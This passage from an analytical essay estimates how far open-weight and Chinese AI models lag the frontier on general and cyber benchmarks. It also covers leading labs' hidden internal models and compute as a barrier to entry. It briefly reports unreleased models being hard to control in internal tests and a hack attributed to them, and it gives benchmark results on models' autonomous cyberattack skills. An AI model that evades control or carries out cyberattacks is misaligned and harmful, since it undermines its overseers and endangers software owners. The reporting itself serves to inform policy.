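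A single new release can change the result by as much. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the overall capability of GLM-5.2, released in June, at about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag on CAISI's tests thus fell from eight months in April to six in June. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding.

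### Cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. Some need only a technical background, while the hardest normally need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

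The longer figure comes from "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even at release.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also have no active defenders, so they are easier than well-protected real networks. When a model stalls halfway, it may lack cyber skill, or it may be unable to plan and persist through long jobs in general. A general weakness would matter beyond cybersecurity, since customers also want agents that can finish long jobs.

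The lag plausibly narrowed from 2025 to 2026, but this is not firmly established. The two ranges of months overlap, the 2026 figure rests on only two open-weight models, and the 2025 figure comes from internal tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

In July it was unclear whether open-weight developers could repeat the leaders' most recent advances. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI's result did not predict how long others would take to match them. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that Z.ai's next model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five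 months earlier, so the lag was about as long as usual. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they cite an assessment by CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of the ECI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say those months are counted back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the lag at the announcement was probably four to five months, within AISI's range. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, so everyone else had to wait longer.

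The lag also varies within cybersecurity. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. The security firm Irregular found a similar weakness on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

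### Close in one skill, far behind in another

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's general measure. A week after Moonshot announced K3 in July, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published a joint test of its cyber skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the leaders achieved it on an average of 20. In the 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leaders reached step 28.5.

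This is a very large capability gap, but the institutes didn't convert it into a lag. CAISI had earlier scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 came out about three months before K3, so K3 was at least three months behind, and possibly much more. The score gap was so wide partly because the leaders had improved very quickly. Before this test, CAISI's highest published score was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview.

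The estimate for K3 is also unusually uncertain because UK AISI and CAISI based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. K3 showed some strength in the simulated attack, completing all of it in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the two most capable of them did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows more clearly that one model can have different lags on different measures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so the cyber lag was four to five months. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the same date. AISI concludes that the cyber lag has stayed roughly the same since July.

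Models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall on CAISI's tests but only about four months behind in cybersecurity, where it matched Opus 4.6. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's model of November 2025, followed the more familiar pattern of being weaker in cybersecurity. In CAISI's tests, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems (93% against 92%) and almost the same on general knowledge, but on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 74%.

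These differences partly reflect what each developer trains for. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 scored 21% to 24% on ExploitBench in government tests, and two months later Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. The testers differ, but a gain of about 30 points is hard to dismiss. A follower can apparently catch up a long way in one field without training a new base model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be another reason for uneven skills.

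### Which lag matters for the many-developers premise

For the selection argument, the most relevant lag is in the general skills that customers pay for. If private tests measure those skills better than public ones do, a leader has more time before rivals catch up than public scores suggest. A leader that slowed to two-thirds of its normal speed would keep a five-month lead for 15 months, and a nine-month lead for 27, over a rival moving at the leader's normal speed.

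Even a long average lag doesn't protect all of a leader's income. Many customers don't need the best model. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A model eight months behind can still take the routine part of a leader's business at that price. Followers also do well in coding, which brings in much of the leaders' revenue. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second only to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test built from difficult software projects.

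The lag in dangerous skills determines how long defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes available to anyone, without the original developer's safeguards. Four to seven months is a short time to secure the world's software, but we can't infer from it whether careful developers will lose to careless ones. Cybersecurity is the only dangerous skill with a well-measured lag. For biology, there is little more than a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

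Skill at AI research could matter most in the long run, because a developer whose models speed up its own research might overtake the leader. No published test seems to measure the lag in this skill. The closest is PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent tries to improve a small language model by training it further. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ranks GLM-5.2 first among all models on this test, which would mean no lag. But according to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai itself claims only that GLM-5.2 ranks first among open-source models.

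METR's tests, which include some machine-learning engineering, suggest the opposite. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model of November 2025 scored about the same on them as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. Neither test covers the harder parts of research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, so the lag most relevant to overtaking is unknown.

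## Models the leaders have not released

All the lags above compare released models, but a developer can use a model for months before releasing it. In late 2026 Anthropic's best internal model was probably one to four months ahead of its best public one. An open-weight model four months behind the public frontier was therefore five to eight months behind Anthropic's best internal model. Followers have unreleased models too, which makes the gap between developers harder to estimate.

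### From GPT-4 to Mythos

SemiAnalysis estimates that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release on 14 March 2023, which would mean OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. OpenAI presumably spent some of that time turning the raw model into a product, so it did not have the finished GPT-4 in August, but it did have something close to it when the public had nothing similar.

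OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a better-documented case, because OpenAI announced it 117 days before releasing it. Epoch AI dates the announcement to 20 December 2024 and the release to 16 April 2025. So when DeepSeek's R1 seemed only just behind OpenAI in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced o3.

The lags among the leaders are much longer when counted from o3's announcement in December instead of its release in April. From the announcement, Google took 167 days (not 50) to reach 145 points on the ECI, xAI took 201 and Anthropic took 283. These figures overstate how far behind the three rivals were, since they presumably also had their models for a while before releasing them, and OpenAI may have improved o3 before its release.

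In April 2026, Anthropic gave some outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. Since then, it has offered one underlying model under two names, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

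This arrangement keeps little general capability from the public, but it matters a lot in cybersecurity. People without Anthropic's approval may not have had access to a model with cyber skills comparable to Mythos 5's until November, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became available.

Governments can restrict a release too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An order like that can leave a customer in Berlin without access to a released model, so a lag measured from the release date may not reflect when that customer could use it.

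### Anthropic's internal models in late 2026

The best figures come from Anthropic itself. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on the company's released and unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, lists their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

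| Month in 2026 | Best Claude model released that month | Score | Internal model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | 169.9 | Not given | |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Anthropic's points are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's, partly because Anthropic also uses internal benchmarks. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in September, 7 points lower than on Anthropic's. The gap between models therefore has to be converted to months using the rate at which Anthropic's own scores rise.

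The public models gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or 1.9 a month. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap is 3.6 months of progress. The internal models gained 10.5 points from August to November, or 3.5 a month, and at that rate the gap is two months.

Looking back through the scores, as Raschka did for open-weight models, gives a similar answer. On 4 December, Anthropic's best public model was still Fable 5.2, but the company already had a better one in September. The public was therefore 65 to 94 days behind, depending on the day in September.

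The gap appears to have grown quickly, from 1.2 points to 6.9, but three pairs of scores are weak evidence, and the exact dates matter. If Anthropic had its August model before it released Fable 5.1, the best public Claude model was then Fable 5, and the gap was already 5.9 points.

Much less is known about OpenAI's lead over its own public models. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts this as a gap on top of the large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

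Nobody can reliably turn that difference into months of capability, because loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points worse on Anthropic's index. Kaplan gave no capability score for OpenAI's unreleased model, because Anthropic didn't have one.

### Mathematical proofs and worried employees

Some internal models have also produced public results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

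These proofs show that the internal models are very strong in mathematics, but it is hard to tell from them how far those models are ahead of the public ones, because a laboratory can use far more computing power on a problem than an ordinary customer can. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run that used 31 million word fragments with the roughly 3 million available in the same time on a $200-a-month plan. To separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra computing power, someone would have to run the public model on the same problem with the same computing power.

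*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

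OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The same article gives some support for this claim, since it attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

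The sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, so "far more powerful" could mean many things. Anthropic's own scores suggest that, at Anthropic, the phrase meant a few months of very fast progress, but there is no similar check for OpenAI.

### Adding the hidden lead to the lag

Suppose the best open-weight model matches a model that the leader released *L* months ago, and the leader had reached that level internally *k* months before the release. The open-weight model is then *L* + *k* months behind the leader's internal frontier. The evidence on *k* is as follows:

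| Basis for the estimate | *k*, in months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, from the end of training to release | 7.2 |
| o3, from announcement to release | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, from the end of training to release (SemiAnalysis's estimate) | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on its release date, compared with Anthropic's September internal model | 1.3–2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on 4 December, compared with the same internal model | 2.1–3.1 |
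| Anthropic's November internal model, 6.9 points ahead at recent speeds | 2.0–3.6 |

Excluding GPT-4, which is an old and unusually long case, *k* is about one to four months. Adding Epoch AI's average public lag of four months gives a total of five to eight months, and using its stricter average of six months gives seven to ten. A delay as long as GPT-4's would turn a four-month lag into eleven months.

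Strictly, *k* should be the release delay for the level the follower has reached, not the leader's current hidden lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, so its *k* is how long Anthropic had that level of capability before releasing Fable 5.1. The 6.9 points that Anthropic held back in November will affect measured lags only when followers reach that level, perhaps well into 2027.

Followers also hold models back. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the scores he compares earlier, with private models. If a follower had its model for *j* months before releasing it, the lag between the two developers is

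L + k − j

If the public lag is four months, the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, the actual lag is six months. If both wait equally long, the actual lag equals the public lag. There is very little evidence on *j*, the follower's wait. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before everyone else, so *j* isn't zero, but open-weight developers probably wait less than the leaders do because they need downloads to attract users.

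*j* is irrelevant to what the public can download, so the right sum for that question is *L* + *k*. The selection argument is about one developer overtaking another, so it requires *L* + *k* − *j*.

### Why the gap may widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the leaders to hold back more. One reason he gives is that the same delay covers a larger difference in capability as progress speeds up. Three months of progress adds 5.7 points at the pace of Anthropic's public models and 10.5 points at the pace of its internal ones.

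He also expects the delay to grow. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks such as slide design that its own researchers don't need. This work takes effort away from building the next model. If a company thinks that building superintelligence first would earn it far more than selling today's products, it will start to see release as a distraction.

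Some evidence suggests that early access is valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while only OpenAI had it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that higher productivity let his team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of some of his plans, and it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research went. But if internal models speed up research even modestly, a leading developer that withholds them extends its lead as well as hiding it.

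Patel wants a rule that no developer may use a model to build its successor until that model has been public for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too poorly controlled for public release is also too poorly controlled to help design a more capable one. The rule would cap how far the models used in this research could be ahead of public ones, though a company could still keep a model unreleased for other purposes.

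Companies that need revenue to pay for computing power, however, can't withhold their best models for long if a rival is selling something nearly as good. The hidden lead should therefore be longest when the gap between competitors' released models is widest.

### What rivals lose and what they imagine

Rivals cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot access. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader's public model, and the leader's internal model is three months ahead of its public one. The follower starts seven months behind the internal model. If the leader releases nothing for a year but keeps progressing at its normal speed, the follower spends four months catching up with the last public model. With nothing left to copy, it then advances at 30% of the leader's speed and makes 2.4 months' worth of progress in the remaining eight. It ends the year 12.6 months behind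 the leader's internal model.

Public rankings would give the opposite impression, because after four months the follower would match the leader's best released model, and other copiers would do the same. The number of developers near the top of the rankings would rise while the number at the real frontier fell, perhaps to one. So if the leaders have stopped releasing their best work, a crowded public leaderboard is weak evidence that many developers are at the frontier. It is still good evidence of price competition, because customers can only buy what is on sale.

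Secrecy does much less to slow a rival with strong research of its own, though it keeps that rival from knowing how far ahead the leader is. Between two such developers, the true lead is the public lead plus the leader's hidden lead minus the rival's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leads over their nearest rivals on public scores have been about one and a half to four months. If each side's hidden lead is between one and four months, the apparent leader could be anywhere from seven months ahead to one and a half months behind.

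A careful developer that reads about a rival's "far more powerful" model can't tell whether it is two months behind or a year, so it may abandon a safety method or cut its testing to catch up with a lead that doesn't exist. Disclosure might not help, though, because the race models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Armstrong and colleagues give conflicting results on whether secrecy makes developers less careful.

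The companies have begun to disclose more. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged that shared safety measures were worth it. Anthropic has been more guarded about its research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

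Both companies have also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could report how large a lead is without revealing how to build the model that created it. Google had published no comparable figures by early December, so outsiders could not tell whether two or three developers were at the internal frontier.

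## Computing power as a barrier to entry

A follower can overtake a leader only if it has enough computing power to do its own research. In 2026 the training run for a model near the frontier cost between ten million and several hundred million dollars, which many companies could afford. The experiments leading up to such a run, and the chips used to serve customers afterwards, cost OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year each. A shortage of chips is therefore a much greater obstacle to overtaking the leaders than to coming close to them.

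### The price of one run

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It said that this now-famous figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. Those experiments had already shown which design, data and settings would work, so one full run was enough. A newcomer with $5.6 million could pay for one run of the same size, but would have to choose these without testing them first.

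V3's figures are still useful for converting compute into money. On paper, an Nvidia H100 chip performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the chips that trained V3 achieved about a sixth of that. At $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP therefore costs

10²⁴ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 1/6 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $1.7 million

Applying this rate to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute gives the following costs:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run |
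|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $110 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | $840 million |

Chip prices add to the uncertainty. Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated speed of one H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour in August 2025. Prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, to close to $2. Late buyers can pay far more. From October 2026, Google was to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That works out at $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, GPT-5's run would cost $250 million.

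In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, that is less than $170 million each. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that many of them took far less. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

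### The experiments behind the run

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion of it went to research and development. GPT-5's training run would have taken 1.4% of that $8 billion, and only 7% even if the estimate for the run were five times too low. OpenAI trained other models that year too, but most of the $8 billion probably went to experiments, including failed runs and runs it never meant to release. By the end of the year, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. At V3's efficiency, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP every four days.

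Anthropic's spending looks similar. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Kaplan's disclosure therefore mainly shows that the final training run has become a small part of the cost of developing frontier AI, and it is only weak evidence that development has become cheap.

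How much does a shortage of chips for experiments slow a developer down? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A developer needs researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. In this model, a developer that matches the leader's researchers but has a tenth of its research compute advances at 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of the leader's speed. If a safety method slowed the leader to two-thirds of its normal speed, as in Yudkowsky's estimate for a careful project, a rival with equally good researchers would need 41% of the leader's research compute to gain on it.

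The model's exponents are based on judgement, and it covers only software progress, which *My picture of the present in AI* puts at perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress. Still, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and argues that growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration.

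The same model gives a rough estimate of how much safety work slows a developer by using its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Taking 6% of the compute away from other research would slow that research by about 3%, so a developer four months ahead of an otherwise equally fast rival would keep its lead for about 12 years. The 6% figure covers one week at one company, which decided what to count as safety work. It also leaves out staff time and delayed releases, which may slow a developer much more. But safety research now uses too little compute to make any developer lose the race.

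### Serving customers

The other half of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025 went mostly to running its models for customers. This cost grows with sales, so a newcomer with few customers can start small. But a rival that wants to take over a leader's customers needs enough chips to serve them.

That could slow selection down, because customers can't all leave a careful developer at once if other developers lack the computing power to serve them. If half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers at the end of 2025, that was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, while xAI had about 640,000 in total. Even if xAI had stopped all its research, it could not have taken on all of OpenAI's customers unless its models needed less computing power to run. Chips were scarce elsewhere too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's topic page *AI scaling* reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.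 Supply was also growing quickly, though. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as fast as raw computing power, because newer chips suit that work better.

Open-weight models weaken this protection. Cloud companies can run them on their own chips, so the developer doesn't have to buy chips to serve users. But the developer also gives up much of the income from serving, which could help pay for experiments.

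### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates computing power at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1 million or more for Anthropic, and 0.6 to 0.7 million for xAI. In September, Epoch AI released fuller estimates in a data explorer, *AI Chip Users*, which counts the chips each developer can use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google owns far more than it gives to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

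The last column below applies Greenblatt's model to these estimates, assuming that the developers differ only in compute and devote the same share of it to research.

| Developer | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions, with 90% interval) | Research speed relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 96% |
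| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 84% |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 78% |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 64% |

Economists summarise a distribution like this with an effective number of competitors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five equal developers give 5, and one developer with nearly everything gives a number close to 1. OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' combined chips, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and xAI 10%. The effective number is

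1 / (0.283² + 0.257² + 0.194² + 0.162² + 0.103²) ≈ 4.5

It was 4.6 a year earlier, although the five developers' combined capacity quadrupled over that year. Google DeepMind's estimate is the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips internally, but varying it across its whole interval only moves the result between 4.1 and 4.6.

By this measure, the frontier is about as crowded as it can be with five developers. It is narrower by test scores, since only Anthropic and OpenAI were within 5 points of the top in September. Chips alone are clearly not enough. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when its best model was 22 points behind the leader. Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5, although its training run was much larger.

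The last column suggests which developers could take advantage of a careful leader. If OpenAI slowed by a fifth, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would gain on it, Meta would almost keep pace, and xAI would fall further behind. If it slowed by a third, Meta would gain on it too. Those two or three rivals are far fewer than the eight developers within 10 points of the top, but the selection argument requires only one of them to be careless. The column is not a forecast. Anthropic took first place in June 2026 despite starting the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's chips.

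The distribution has probably become less even since then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple the year before, and Epoch AI expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their capacity by the end of the year. If they did, and the other three tripled theirs in line with the world total, the effective number would fall to 4.3, or to 3.8 if the other three only doubled theirs. Some developers also now rent computing capacity to others. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents an entire data centre and part of another to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

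### The cost of entering from outside

The five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their share of the world's supply depends on how quickly buyers install new chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in operation, and the five had just over half. Epoch AI's best guess is that they had less than half. The remaining chips ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else.

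An outsider with money can rent chips. Reflection AI, an American start-up, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for them, or $1.8 billion a year. At the price Google is paying, that would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. xAI is the newcomer that came closest to the top on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Colossus, its first large data centre, cost about $6 billion in 2024. The $10 million run for Kimi K2.5 is therefore a very poor guide to the price of entry.

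Renting also makes a developer dependent on its suppliers. Google and SpaceX both supply chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Either could decline to renew its contract, though so far both have preferred to keep the rental income. Lack of money seems to be a smaller problem for the leading developers. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' computing power, but this is much less reassuring for a start-up without Anthropic's revenue.

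### Chinese developers and the export rules

Chinese developers have far fewer chips. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Shilov reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad because it could not make enough to meet demand at home (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

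In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used the cooling equipment on its buildings to calculate how much power the buildings could use, and then how many Huawei chips that power would run. They estimated that the chips in operation were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

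Even so, the Inner Mongolian site is big enough for a frontier training run. If its chips ran at a sixth of their rated speed, as V3's did, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks and one the size of Kimi K2.5's in two and a half days. Chinese developers can find enough chips for a final training run, but they are much shorter of chips for running experiments beforehand and serving customers afterwards.

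By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, each with about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. These chips gave the whole country about 690,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than xAI had three months earlier. Chinese companies also rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. The total is about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. China's real total is higher, because this sum leaves out weaker Huawei chips, chips from other Chinese makers and Nvidia chips already in China, but several leading developers and many other companies have to share it. If one Chinese developer had a fifth of the 1.7 million and OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2026, then in Greenblatt's model that developer would advance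 through its own research at about a quarter of OpenAI's speed.

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain those licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule was in effect by 19 November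 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

The rule is too recent to have had a visible effect on models. The forecast in ServerNews that China's rented capacity would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 predates it. Greenblatt's model implies that Chinese developers' research would slow by about a third if they lost all their rented chips and kept only the 690,000 from Huawei. The actual loss would be smaller, because they have other chips, Huawei keeps making more, and some renters will get around the rule. Distillation also helps them do more with the chips they have, but they still need chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

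Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed other bills. For the selection argument, effective controls would reduce the number of developers able to overtake a careful American leader, but they would not restrict its American rivals.

### Less compute for the same capability

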